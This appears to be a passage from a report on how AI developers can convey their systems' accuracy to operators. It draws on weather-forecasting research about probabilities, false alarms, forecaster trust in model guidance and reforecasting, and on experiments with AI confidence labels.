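Suppose the system summarises contracts, each summary contains 20 statements, and errors occur independently. If the developer means that 90% of the statements are correct, only about 12% of the summaries are free of errors. If the developer means that 90% of the summaries are free of errors, about 99.5% of the statements are correct. An operator who assumes the second meaning when the developer intends the first will expect errors in 10% of the summaries, but about 88% will contain them.

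Operators also need to know which cases were tested, because a result for short residential leases may not apply to shipping contracts. They need to know the scoring rule as well, because a grader who looks only for false statements will pass a summary that a stricter grader would fail for leaving out an important clause. A more useful message would be: "Lawyers checked 500 summaries of residential leases. In 450 they found no false statement and no missing obligation." This gives the reference class and the scoring rule, and an operator can tell whether the next job is a residential lease.

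Operators often know their own work well, so they may not misread accuracy figures the way people in the rain surveys misread forecasts. A developer can find out by testing the message on a few operators. Asking them what "90%" means may not reveal much, because 58 per cent of those who answered that kind of question in Eugene restated the probability. A better question is how many of the next 20 summaries they expect to contain a mistake.

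### What people already expect

Most people assume a forecast is uncertain even when it gives only a single value. Ripberger and colleagues cite surveys by Morss, Demuth and Lazo and by Joslyn and Savelli in which large majorities did so. People also trust forecasts less the further ahead they extend, and trust them more for some kinds of weather than for others. An AI developer who publishes no error rates therefore leaves operators to make their own estimates.

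These expectations are partly right. In the Atlantic in 2025, for example, the hurricane center's track errors were roughly twice as large five days ahead as three days ahead. Someone who hears only "24 degrees on Saturday" should allow a wider margin if they hear it on Monday than if they hear it on Friday.

A well-calibrated probability already takes lead time into account, so people who discount it again for lead time make it less accurate. The hurricane center's seven-day cyclone probabilities for the Atlantic were mostly too low already, so discounting them would have made the error worse.

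It might help more to tell people what they would gain by waiting for a later forecast. *Communicating uncertainty in weather forecasts* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2025) gives the example of a professional who must decide whether to cancel a trip because of heavy rain. If the professional knew that the forecast issued one day ahead turns out better than the one issued five days ahead, say, nine times out of ten, they could weigh the chance of a better forecast against the trouble of cancelling late.

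People also expect forecasters to exaggerate. According to Gill, users who hear that a severe event has a medium likelihood often assume the forecaster has overstated it and "decode" it to something lower. That habit would have helped them with The Weather Channel's wet bias, but not with the National Weather Service's rain forecasts of 2008–10, which were slightly too low on average.

Other common expectations are mistaken. Ripberger and colleagues report that people tend to see a forecast as more accurate when it contains a higher probability, so a 70 per cent chance of sun seems more accurate than a 30 per cent chance of rain. People also tend to think that an event forecast for some time in the coming week is more likely to happen towards the end of that week. Operators who share the first belief would prefer an AI system whose stated confidence is usually 95 per cent to one whose stated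 confidence is usually 70 per cent, even if only the second is well calibrated.

### Whether a number improves decisions

People who can't define a probability may still make better decisions when given one. The best-known tests use a game adapted from *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*, by Roulston, Bolton and colleagues. In 2012 Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published three experiments in which students played the manager of a road maintenance company. In the first, 284 students decided on each of 120 winter nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money, and they paid a $6,000 penalty if they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing. By the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17 per cent.

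Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw the probability of frost, such as 20 per cent, and a third saw the same information as a frequency, "20 out of 100 days like this". The fourth saw a recommendation to salt or not to salt, which the computer worked out from the 17 per cent threshold. For half of the nights the forecasts were off by 3.3°F on average, and for the other half by 6.5°F. These are the results for students who had the more accurate forecasts first:

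| Shown with the temperature | Average loss per night compared with the best policy | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Salted when it wasn't worthwhile | Failed to salt when it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.1 | 30% | 51% |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.2 | 22% | 51% |
| Probability | $223 | 2.6 | 10% | 65% |
| Frequency | $205 | 2.8 | 21% | 54% |

The last two columns cover only nights with more accurate forecasts and a chance of frost between 10 and 23 per cent, where the decision was hardest.

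Both groups given a number made better decisions than the group given only a temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. Their decisions and trust also declined less when the forecasts got worse. The recommendation made no significant difference, although following it every night would have been the best policy. On average, students followed it for only three nights before first disregarding it.

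Students who saw a probability wasted less salt, but they also more often failed to salt when they should have, perhaps because a 20 per cent chance of frost sounds small. In the third experiment, students who saw both a number and a recommendation made better decisions overall than those who saw only a temperature. Even so, when the chance of frost was only just high enough to justify salting, they failed to salt on more than half of those nights.

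Bad early experience also seemed to cancel the benefit. None of the formats made a significant difference to the decisions of students who got the less accurate forecasts first. Even after the forecasts improved, these students trusted them less than other students had at the start.

All four groups would have done better in the game by ignoring the forecasts and salting every night. With the more accurate forecasts, this would have cost only $76 a night more than the best policy, and with the less accurate ones it was the best policy. The prize may have discouraged students from salting every night, because doing so would have left them with exactly $24,000 of play money, and they earned a real dollar only for every $1,000 above that.

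Most later studies also find that giving people probabilities helps. Ripberger and colleagues report that in nearly all the studies they reviewed, people who saw a probability made better decisions, trusted the information more or understood the forecast better than people who saw a single value. But the evidence is less independent than it looks, because Joslyn is an author of at least eight of the 15 studies the review cites for this.

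### False alarms

If people ignore recommendations because so many turn out to be unnecessary, one remedy is to issue fewer. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested this with another version of the salting game. The penalty was now $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 20 per cent. A comparison group received no recommendations. The other groups were advised to salt when the chance of frost was at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group.

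At the 20 per cent threshold, 64 per cent of the recommendations to salt were false alarms. Raising the threshold to 30 per cent reduced this to 60 per cent and had no significant effect on decisions, trust or compliance. When the threshold stayed at 20 per cent and the probability of frost was added, students followed the advice more often. The expected cost of their decisions fell from $1,050 to $991 a night, compared with $920 if they had followed the advice every time.

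Even the group with the fewest false alarms had them 53 per cent of the time, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a system that rarely gives a false alarm.

Real warnings can have an even worse record. Over one five-year period, 74 per cent of US tornado warnings were false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, tested whether more people were hurt in parts of the United States where false alarms were more common. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes their conclusion that a higher recent rate of local false alarms "significantly increases tornado fatalities and injuries".

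A survey found that residents of the south-eastern United States overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, and that their estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. The actual rate also didn't predict whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to act.

The two findings are hard to reconcile. Casualties are the outcome that matters, but places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that also affect how many people die. In surveys, researchers ask people directly about their behaviour, but the answers don't always match what people do. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) called the research on how accuracy affects responses to tornado warnings "incomplete and inconclusive". There is some evidence that people tolerate false alarms about hurricanes,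 since most of those who evacuate unnecessarily appear willing to evacuate again.

A developer who makes an AI system warn less often, hoping operators will take its warnings more seriously, therefore accepts more missed faults for an uncertain gain. In the salting game, at least, it worked better to show how likely the problem was.

### Words, numbers and pictures

Many forecasters prefer words such as "possible" or "likely", but people interpret these words differently depending on what is being forecast. Ripberger and colleagues give the example of someone who might take a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1 to 5 per cent, but a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10 to 15 per cent. They recommend always putting a number next to the word, as in "possible (20% to 30% chance)".

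Gill describes a five-point scale that W. E. Cooke proposed in 1906, in which a 4 meant that the forecast was fairly certain but "may be wrong about once in 10 times". Defining the words helps, but Dhami and Mandel warn in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that verbal terms remain imprecise even when they come with numerical ranges.

Whether the number is a percentage or a frequency seems to matter less. Ripberger and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either. In one study they describe, frequencies reduced errors, but most of the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the reference class. "Nine out of ten" may sometimes be clearer than "90%" simply because it prompts the writer to say nine out of ten of what.

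Schulze, Popovic and Fleischhut (2022), in *How to communicate uncertainty in weather warnings to the public*, found that people responded to warnings in the same way whether the probability was in words or numbers. Telling them how low the probability usually is when weather services issue a warning helped more, especially when the probability in the warning was itself low. The students who left the roads unsalted at 20 per cent had no such reference point. An operator may ignore a "5% chance of a serious bug", but might not if also told that the company checks anything above 2%.

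Pictures can help people who find numbers difficult, but no format is best for every purpose. Ripberger and colleagues favour simple maps and descriptive labels and advise against bar charts for probabilities. Colours can make small differences in probability look large. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology once used warm colours on its seasonal rainfall maps wherever the chance of above-average rain was below 50 per cent. According to Gill, users often concluded that yellow areas would be dry and green ones wet, even where the probabilities were 49 and 51 per cent. The bureau later used white or grey for all probabilities between 40 and 60 per cent.

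The hurricane cone, which widens along the storm's predicted path, is probably the most familiar forecast graphic in the United States. Gill commends it because people who see a single line may assume they are safe if the line misses them. But people outside the cone may wrongly feel safe too. The cone shows where the centre of the storm is likely to go, not how far the wind and rain will reach, so a town outside it can be badly hit even if the centre stays inside. The centre can also leave the cone, because the cone assumes an average forecast error and some errors are larger.

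The cone's widening is also misleading. The cone widens because forecast errors grow with lead time, but it can look as though the storm itself will grow. A note on the map explains what the cone means, and Gill calls that note "very important".

Some of this advice rests on weak evidence. Ripberger and colleagues rated studies of verbal expressions low on validity and noted that experiments on numbers rarely use representative samples of the US population. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (2025), which surveyed earlier reviews of risk communication, found that most of them concerned health and that North American and European studies dominated. *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, the published version of the 327-study review, still concludes that ordinary people can use probabilities and generally decide better with them if forecasters present them well.

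### Outside the laboratory

The salting game is much simpler than real road salting. The students had one decision to make, knew exactly what each mistake would cost and learned the result at once, and only a few dollars were at stake. A road manager has to consider more than the overnight temperature, and someone deciding whether to flee a hurricane may never have faced one. When Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, officials warned residents under mandatory evacuation orders of "certain death", but 40 per cent of them stayed.

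Work with professional users answers part of this objection. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue between scientists* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) describes introducing probability forecasts to emergency managers, road workers and electricity grid operators in Germany. Some of these users hadn't asked for probabilities or had said they preferred a single forecast. Because people's stated preferences often differ from what they choose at work, the researchers built five displays into an online system for the emergency managers and recorded which ones the managers opened during real operations.

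Emergency managers also have good reason to want probabilities, because no single yes-or-no warning would suit them all. In an earlier survey about a hypothetical storm, about 30 per cent of them said they would start preparing at a probability of 50 per cent, and about 35 per cent at 70 per cent.

Fundel and colleagues conclude that users need to try probability forecasts in their everyday work before they can appreciate them. This supports the view that professionals can use such forecasts under real conditions, but an experiment would be stronger evidence that the forecasts improve their decisions. Even when emergency managers understand the probabilities well, they often have to wait for an official warning before they act.

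The German weather service considered its probabilities well enough calibrated for weather that occurs on about one to ten days a year in a given place, but its verification results were unstable for anything rarer. An emergency manager can therefore receive a probability for a once-in-a-decade storm, but the service doesn't yet know how well such probabilities match what happens.

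## How professional forecasters learn when to trust a model

Weather forecasters are operators too. Before issuing a forecast, they review the output of several computer models, called guidance, and decide whether to follow, adjust or disregard it. They have worked this way since the late 1950s, and for much of that time meteorologists have scored both the guidance and the final forecast. We therefore know something about when forecasters' changes make a forecast more accurate than the guidance and when they make it less accurate.

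### What forecasters want to know about a new model

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters. Each forecaster looked at one of two prototype AI tools, one that predicted large hail and one that predicted the type of storm likely to form. Beforehand, they rated 20 kinds of information about guidance as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for training and once for daily work.

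At least half of the forecasters called the same seven things essential in both settings. Three were about past performance: how the guidance fails, how well it has matched what happened, and how it compares with other guidance. Forecasters also wanted to compare the guidance with observations, interact with it, know its inputs, and see which inputs had led to a particular output. In training, most also wanted to see its predictions for past cases.

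During the interviews, the forecasters rated the tool's trustworthiness from 0 to 10 before and after reading about its method, training data, test results and developers. The ratings ranged from 2 to 8 before and from 3.5 to 9 after, though three forecasters felt they knew too little to give a first rating. The test results raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters and lowered it for none. One forecaster's rating rose from 2 to 8, but that forecaster still wanted personal experience with the tool before trusting it further. Another said that using new guidance once or twice was not enough.

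Nearly everything the forecasters read made them trust the tools more. But these ratings measure trust rather than reliance, and the interviews can't show whether the forecasters would have relied on the tools in the right cases.

One forecaster described how experienced forecasters build up a "catalog or library in their mind" of which model tends to do better in each weather pattern. Each entry is in effect a task region. Forecasters also learn each model's usual errors and correct for them. Cains and colleagues found that this knowledge comes from repeated use. Forecasters first read about a new model, then explore it outside their forecasting duties, and then watch how it does in real weather. Because they have little time during a storm, some go back to a new tool afterwards and ask whether it would have helped.

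When a forecaster leaves, what they know about a model's errors is lost unless it has been written down. *KMWN MOS Verification* (2024) tested several versions of MOS guidance at the Mount Washington Observatory, which forecasts for the high summits of New Hampshire. It turned the results into guidelines for new forecasters, meant to replace some of the years of experience they would otherwise need. The worst errors occurred in several distinct weather situations, so a newcomer can't rely on a single warning sign.

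*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) added 13 interviews about coastal fog to the original 16. Nobody interviewed opposed using AI, although forecasters who did may have declined to take part. Some worried that AI models would miss rare events, or that colleagues would come to trust a tool and use it in conditions its training data didn't cover. The tests on record-breaking weather in section 4 suggest they were right to worry.

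Several forecasters also expected AI guidance to keep learning from its own errors. Wirz and colleagues point out that developers usually leave a trained model unchanged until they retrain it. The misconception is common. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), for example, describes AI weather models as able to learn from their mistakes and correct "on-the-fly". A forecaster who believed that might notice in June that a model's forecasts weakened storms too soon, and assume that the model had corrected the error by September.

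### When forecasters improve on guidance

Much of the evidence on human adjustments concerns model output statistics, or MOS, which the National Weather Service has produced since the 1970s. MOS produces forecasts for particular places using past relationships between a weather model's output and the observed weather. For example, if the model has usually been two degrees too warm in a certain valley, MOS lowers the model's forecast there.

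In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics*, Baars, Mass and Albright compared forecasters with four versions of MOS in 30 US cities from July to early November 2003. The forecasters' temperature predictions were off by 2.35°F on average. Each version of MOS did worse, with average errors of 2.56 to 2.68°F, but a simple average of the four did slightly better than the forecasters, at 2.29°F.

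The averaged guidance was too cool in summer and too warm in autumn. The forecasters' temperatures were off in the same direction but by less, so they evidently knew about these biases and partly corrected for them.

Mass and Baars (2005), in *The Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts*, extended the comparison to a full year, using three versions of MOS. The average of the three versions matched or beat the forecasters at nearly all 29 locations. Forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day of the forecast and when temperatures were far from normal.

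"Unusual weather" is too vague a category for deciding when forecasters should overrule guidance. In the shorter study, Baars and colleagues also looked at days when the temperature had changed by at least 10°F since the day before. On those days the forecasters were off by 3.64°F and the averaged guidance by 3.48°F. The studies covered different seasons, which may explain some of the discrepancy between their results, but a sudden change is also different from a departure from normal.

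Results also vary by place. *The Performance of MOS in the Digital Age* (Ruth, Glahn and colleagues, 2009) compared forecasts at about 1,200 locations. For the first three days, some offices in the central plains improved on MOS daytime temperatures by up to 26 per cent, while some in the mountainous West made MOS temperatures up to 31 per cent worse.

Part of that difference came from the scoring. MOS predicts the temperature at the weather station, but forecasters were predicting it for a grid of points 5 km apart. In the mountains, the nearest point may be much higher or lower than the station. When Ruth and colleagues compared the forecasters with a version of MOS on the same grid, the forecasters did better, especially in the West. But scoring may not explain the whole difference. In an earlier test of forecasts four to seven days ahead in the West, gridded MOS had smaller errors than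 the forecasters even at 121 remote stations that had no MOS forecasts.

The size of an adjustment matters too. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues examined changes that forecasters at a US national centre made to MOS temperatures in 2012. Small changes were frequent and reduced the error by about 5 per cent. Changes of more than 8°F were rare but usually in the right direction, and they reduced the error by about 15 per cent. The forecasters seem to have been good at recognising when MOS was badly wrong.

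But the forecasters had better guidance than MOS. Five to seven days ahead, forecasts from the European centre's model, averaged over many runs and corrected for past bias, were more accurate than the forecasters' own. For heavy rain, a corrected blend of models did about as well as the forecasters. So they may have improved on MOS partly by consulting better models. Novak and colleagues recommend that forecasters start from the most accurate guidance and change it only when their confidence is high.

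Forecasters can also add something when their forecasts are no better than the computer's. Stern's *The Future Role of Humans in the Weather Forecasting Process* describes a Melbourne trial of a program that averaged official forecasts with automated ones. Over a year of forecasts for one to seven days ahead, the official forecasts explained 33.4 per cent of the variation in the weather, and the combined forecasts explained 41.3 per cent. The official forecasters already had computer guidance, so they had probably given it too little weight. But in an earlier 100-day trial, the automated forecasts alone were barely better than the official ones, so the gain must have come from combining different information.

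### Snellman's warning

In 1977 Leonard Snellman, who headed scientific services for the National Weather Service's Western Region, warned that forecasters were giving up their own analysis of the weather. His paper, *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, describes how a forecaster could come to work, accept the automated guidance, put it into words and go home. He called this "meteorological cancer" and partly blamed the incentives, because managers usually criticised forecasters who departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised those who departed from it and were right.

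Some managers wanted people to forecast only the first few hours and leave the rest to computers. Snellman doubted that forecasters who normally accepted computer guidance would perform well in a critical situation, and compared them to athletes who play important games without practising.

The evidence of decline was thin. Snellman pointed to a slight fall in the quality of Chicago's forecasts, but acknowledged that it might have other causes. Cooley, Zbar and colleagues found in *National Weather Service Public Forecast Verification Summary* that from 1973 to 1978 forecasters still did better than guidance nationally, but by a generally shrinking margin. That could mean forecasters were contributing less, or only that the guidance was improving.

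Thirty years later, Stern observed that forecasts had kept getting more accurate, contrary to Snellman's prediction, although guidance had become harder for forecasters to improve on. Forecasters may still have become worse at analysing the weather, because better guidance could have hidden the decline. Finding out would require testing them without guidance.

Snellman's remedy was to send forecasters their scores. Every week from December 1975, the Western Region calculated how much each office's rain probabilities had improved on MOS, ranked the offices and sent them the results. Using MOS as the baseline made it fair to compare wet places with dry ones. The forecasters' lead over guidance had been narrowing, but it widened that winter.

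This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one winter and has no comparison group, and Snellman was promoting the scheme. The top office, San Francisco, also had continuous film loops of satellite pictures, which Snellman thought contributed to its success.

The choice of score also mattered. At 16 airports, forecasters correctly predicted 28 per cent of the occasions when cloud was below 1,000 feet, while MOS predicted only 11 per cent. Under the official scoring system, the two scored about the same. The percentages leave out false alarms, so they don't prove that the forecasters were better, but a forecaster who saw only the official score would not have known there was a difference to investigate.

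### How the hurricane center adopted AI models

The US National Hurricane Center and its partners verified new AI models before using any of them for operational decisions, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). During the 2025 season, as forecasters gained experience with the models, the center began using them as guidance for official forecasts, alongside its existing tools. After two years of evaluation, it was ready to add them to its regular set in 2026.

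Meszaros (2026) notes in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that new models usually take years to refine after their introduction. But Google DeepMind's hurricane model, introduced in June 2025, was already influencing forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, the season's strongest storm, by late October. According to Local 10, the model gave forecasters the confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts days ahead. Hogsett agrees that the AI models provided valuable guidance on Melissa but warns against judging a model by one storm, and says that traditional models did better in other cases.

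Forecasters also had to stop trusting a familiar model. The GFS, the main American weather model, kept predicting that Melissa would turn out to sea, and its five-day track forecasts for the storm were off by about 500 miles on average. Official forecasts are usually less accurate in seasons when the GFS performs poorly. In 2025 its five-day errors in the Atlantic were the largest in 20 years, but the official errors were below their five-year average. Local 10 attributes this to forecasters who noticed the problem early, gave the GFS less weight and used DeepMind's model to counteract it. That is plausible, although they also had other good models to use.

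Even at the center, impressions and scores can differ. Hogsett describes the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model, but in the center's track figures for 2025 (section 3), DeepMind's model beat the official forecast at most lead times.

### Why forecasters can learn from experience

Forecasters can soon detect a model's bias because they can check its forecasts against the actual weather every day. Suppose a model's forecasts for calm winter nights are on average 3 degrees too warm, and the errors have a standard deviation of 4 degrees. After 16 such nights, the average error has a standard error of 1 degree, so the forecaster can be fairly sure that the bias is real. Rare weather is much harder to learn about, because a forecaster may see only a few storms of a particular kind in decades of work.

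Someone also has to show the scores to the person who made the judgement, because memory and appearance can mislead. McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* reports a spring 2024 trial in which forecasters and researchers compared the GFS with three AI models on forecasts about seven days ahead. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days, more often than it ranked best on objective scores, perhaps because its maps showed more realistic detail. A well-written report from an AI system could mislead an operator in the same way.

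Meteorologists score a model's guidance whether or not the forecaster followed it, so a forecaster who overrules a model finds out when the model was right. Many operators of AI systems don't, because once they reject an answer, nobody checks whether it was correct. To find out, they would need to do some jobs both with and without the AI's answer, as section 3 suggested.

An operator who accepts outputs knows only about the errors they catch. Suppose a system makes errors in 40 of 200 outputs. The operator checks 50 at random, which contain 10 errors, and spots 8 of them. If the operator assumes that the unchecked outputs were correct, the error rate appears to be 8 in 200, or 4%, when it is 20%. Dividing by the 50 checked outputs gives 16%, which is still too low because the operator missed two errors. If the operator had checked only outputs that looked suspicious, the error rate among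 them would probably have been higher than 20%, and would have been a poor guide to the rest.

Delayed feedback makes learning even harder. Suppose an operator gives an agent ten coding jobs a week, and faults are usually found three months later. The operator will have assigned about 130 jobs before learning how the first one turned out. If the developer replaces the model every three months, the operator will be learning about a version no longer in use.

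Some outcomes are also open to dispute, such as whether a contract summary left out anything important. Meteorologists face a milder version of this problem. Ruth and colleagues mention that forecasters were concerned about the quality of observations at some weather stations, and that the National Weather Service dropped many stations from its monthly scoring at the forecasters' request. This may have made the scores fairer, but it shows why operators and developers should agree on what counts as correct before they see the results.

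How much an operator can learn from experience with an AI system therefore depends on the work. Someone who uses a system to sort hundreds of invoices a day, and hears from the accounts department within a week about every mistake, has conditions much like a forecaster's. Drafting five-year strategies doesn't offer those conditions, so a year of using a system for that work is weak evidence that a person knows when to trust it.

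### Rerunning a new version on old cases

Frequent updates are a problem even where feedback is good, because a new version can make years of experience out of date. By September 2026, DeepMind was already running WeatherNext 3, an experimental successor to its hurricane model, although forecasters were only in their second season with the existing one (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*).

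Meteorologists have a partial solution called a reforecast, which is a forecast of past weather made with a current model. They give the model only the information available on some date years ago, run it forward, and compare the result with what happened. They repeat this for many dates, and can then sort the results by place, season and type of weather. This gives forecasters a track record for the new version before they use it.

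The seasonal forecasts for 1981–2010 that Weisheimer and Palmer graded (section 4) were of this kind. There is only one winter a year, so collecting the same evidence from live forecasts would have taken 30 years, and the European centre would have replaced the system long before then.

An organisation could do the same when a developer updates an AI system. The organisation would need to keep a set of past jobs, with the original instructions and files, and an agreed standard for marking the results. It would run the new version on all these jobs before operators switched to it, and compare the results with the old version's in each task region.

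Suppose a law firm has 1,000 past jobs in which the old version summarised contracts:

| Type of contract | Jobs | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases | 400 | 380 (95%) | 352 (88%) |
| Supply contracts | 400 | 320 (80%) | 388 (97%) |
| Shipping contracts | 200 | 120 (60%) | 170 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 820 (82%) | 910 (91%) |

The new version makes half as many errors, 90 instead of 180. But the firm's operators have learned to accept summaries of leases unchecked and check everything else. Assuming their checks catch every error, 20 errors got through with the old version, and 48 will get through with the new one unless the operators change their habits. If they know these figures, they can check the leases and accept the supply contracts unchecked, and only 12 errors will get through for the same number of checks.

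A live trial would eventually show the same thing, but an operator who has stopped checking leases is least likely to notice that they have got worse.

Reruns are harder for AI systems than for weather models. The same record of rainfall from a day in 1995 can be used to check any model's forecast, but someone has to mark each new summary. At ten minutes each, 1,000 summaries would take about 167 hours. The firm could start with the lease summaries, which operators accept unchecked, and marking those would take about 67 hours. Software jobs take less work to rerun if automatic tests can judge the results. Rerunning an agent that uses websites would require saved copies of the sites as they were at the time.

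The past cases used to test a model must also be absent from its training data. An AI weather model is trained on records of past weather, so a fair test must use years that were not in those records. A language model may have been trained on published contracts, which makes a firm's private files a better test. Even a fair rerun covers only the kinds of job that people gave the old version.

### When a better version makes the team worse

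*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed experimentally that an update like the law firm's can do harm. Participants worked with an AI system and learned from experience when its recommendations were wrong. When an update made the system more accurate but introduced errors where participants had learned to trust it, the team performed worse.

They proposed measuring an update's compatibility, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the firm's new version is right on 340 of the 380 leases that the old one summarised correctly, and on 12 of the 20 that the old one got wrong. It is then right on 352 of the 400 leases, and its compatibility is 340/380, or 89%. Operators aren't expecting the 40 new errors, because the old version got those leases right.

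Developers can also train a new version to avoid such errors by penalising mistakes on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that this can make updates more compatible, but sometimes makes them less accurate. Losing accuracy is worthwhile only if operators have learned something useful about the old version. If they had been accepting its answers indiscriminately, they would have no good habits to preserve, so the more accurate version would be better.

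If the developer keeps the old version available, the firm in the example could also use it for leases, use the new version for everything else, and check only the shipping contracts. This would let 32 errors through instead of 12, but the firm would have to check only 200 summaries instead of 600.

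## Showing the AI system's confidence case by case

A confidence score on each output is an AI system's nearest equivalent to a daily probability of rain. Researchers have tested whether people use such scores to decide which answers to accept, with mixed results.

### High and low labels

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People first answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI system's answer, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on half the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone were right about 26 per cent of the time.

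The researchers called a label well calibrated if it showed high confidence in correct advice or low confidence in incorrect advice, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with well-calibrated labels and by 2 points on the seven with miscalibrated labels. The other five puzzles had medium labels.

Fregosi and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio for each of two errors. For automation bias, they looked at people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, and compared the number who gave up their answer with the number who kept it. For conservatism bias, a form of undertrust, they looked at people who started with a wrong answer and then saw right advice, and compared the number who kept their answer with the number who switched. A ratio above 1 means the error was more common than the correct response.

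| Advice | Label | The researchers' term | Error measured | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Low | Well calibrated | Automation bias | 0.14 |
| Wrong | High | Miscalibrated | Automation bias | 0.46 |
| Right | High | Well calibrated | Conservatism bias | 0.54 |
| Right | Low | Miscalibrated | Conservatism bias | 6.29 |

People were more willing to follow advice labeled high-confidence, whether the advice was right or wrong. High-confidence labels therefore reduced undertrust but increased automation bias, and low-confidence labels did the opposite. Labels can reduce both errors only if they usually show high confidence when the advice is right and low confidence when it is wrong.

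People also rated how useful the advice was, from 1 to 4. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The averages for well-calibrated and miscalibrated labels were almost the same, at 2.21 and 2.09. A developer who relied on such ratings would mainly learn that people find confident advice more useful.

### What "well calibrated" meant

Meteorologists use "well calibrated" to describe a set of forecasts, not a single one. A perfectly calibrated system is wrong on about 20 of every 100 answers it marks 80%. If 80% counts as high confidence, Fregosi and colleagues' rule would class all of those wrong answers as miscalibrated. To avoid any miscalibrated answers under that rule, a system would have to label every right answer high confidence and every wrong one low confidence, which meteorologists call perfect resolution.

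The experiment therefore mainly shows how much resolution matters. People gained 20 points when the labels always pointed the right way and 2 points when they always pointed the wrong way. On a real system, some labels would point the right way and others the wrong way. Across the 15 puzzles with high or low labels, the average gain was about 12 points. No group saw the advice without labels, so nobody knows whether people would have gained just as much from the advice alone.

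The two kinds of label also appeared on different puzzles, some of which may have been easier to correct than others. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, and the researchers kept wrong advice and miscalibrated labels out of the first three. That may have taught people to trust the labels.

### Probabilities or explanations

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with other kinds of help. In one experiment, 100 students each solved ten visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a grid from eight options. Some worked alone, and the rest saw an AI system's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the image influenced it, or a probability for each option. In another experiment, 80 students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American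 law school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. Each group had 20 people, and the researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles | AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
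| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT | AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw probabilities corrected the most AI errors, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Each group had 20 people who saw four wrong AI answers each, which gave it only 80 chances to correct an error. The probability group corrected 30 and the explanation group 13. The researchers also chose a separate set of puzzles for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60 per cent.

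On the LSAT questions, explanations worked clearly better than probabilities. Students who saw probabilities did no better than those who saw only the AI's answer, and either group would have scored 60 per cent by accepting every AI answer. But this was a poor test of showing probabilities. The ones ChatGPT-5 gave when asked for its confidence were often very high on wrong answers, so students could not have used them to find many of the errors.

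Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem better than a visual one. The prompts also differed. The researchers asked the model to comment on every answer option for the LSAT, which let students compare them, but only to justify its own choice for the visual puzzles.

Setting the AI's accuracy at 60% also affects which kind of help looks best. The model that supplied the probabilities for the visual puzzles is normally right about 88% of the time. If the AI had been that accurate, and students had still accepted right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates, the probability group would have scored about 71% and the explanation group about 76%. The explanation group would have done better because it accepted more of the right answers, and correcting errors matters less when there are few of them. By the same calculation, explanations lead to higher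 scores than probabilities once the AI is right more than about 72% of the time.

The students could have made better use of the AI's probabilities for the visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues applied a simple rule to the probability group's results, taking the AI's answer if its top probability was more than ten percentage points above the next and otherwise keeping the student's. The rule would have scored 69.5 per cent, compared with the students' 60.5. The probabilities were not corrected for calibration, but they were still useful because they helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

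### When a calibrated score misleads

Operators usually have their own view to compare with the system's. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 students answered visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer. When the two disagreed, students who had been least sure of their own answer switched to the AI's 82 per cent of the time, and those who had been most sure switched 36 per cent of the time. Although this seems sensible, it can lead to mistakes even when the AI's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated.

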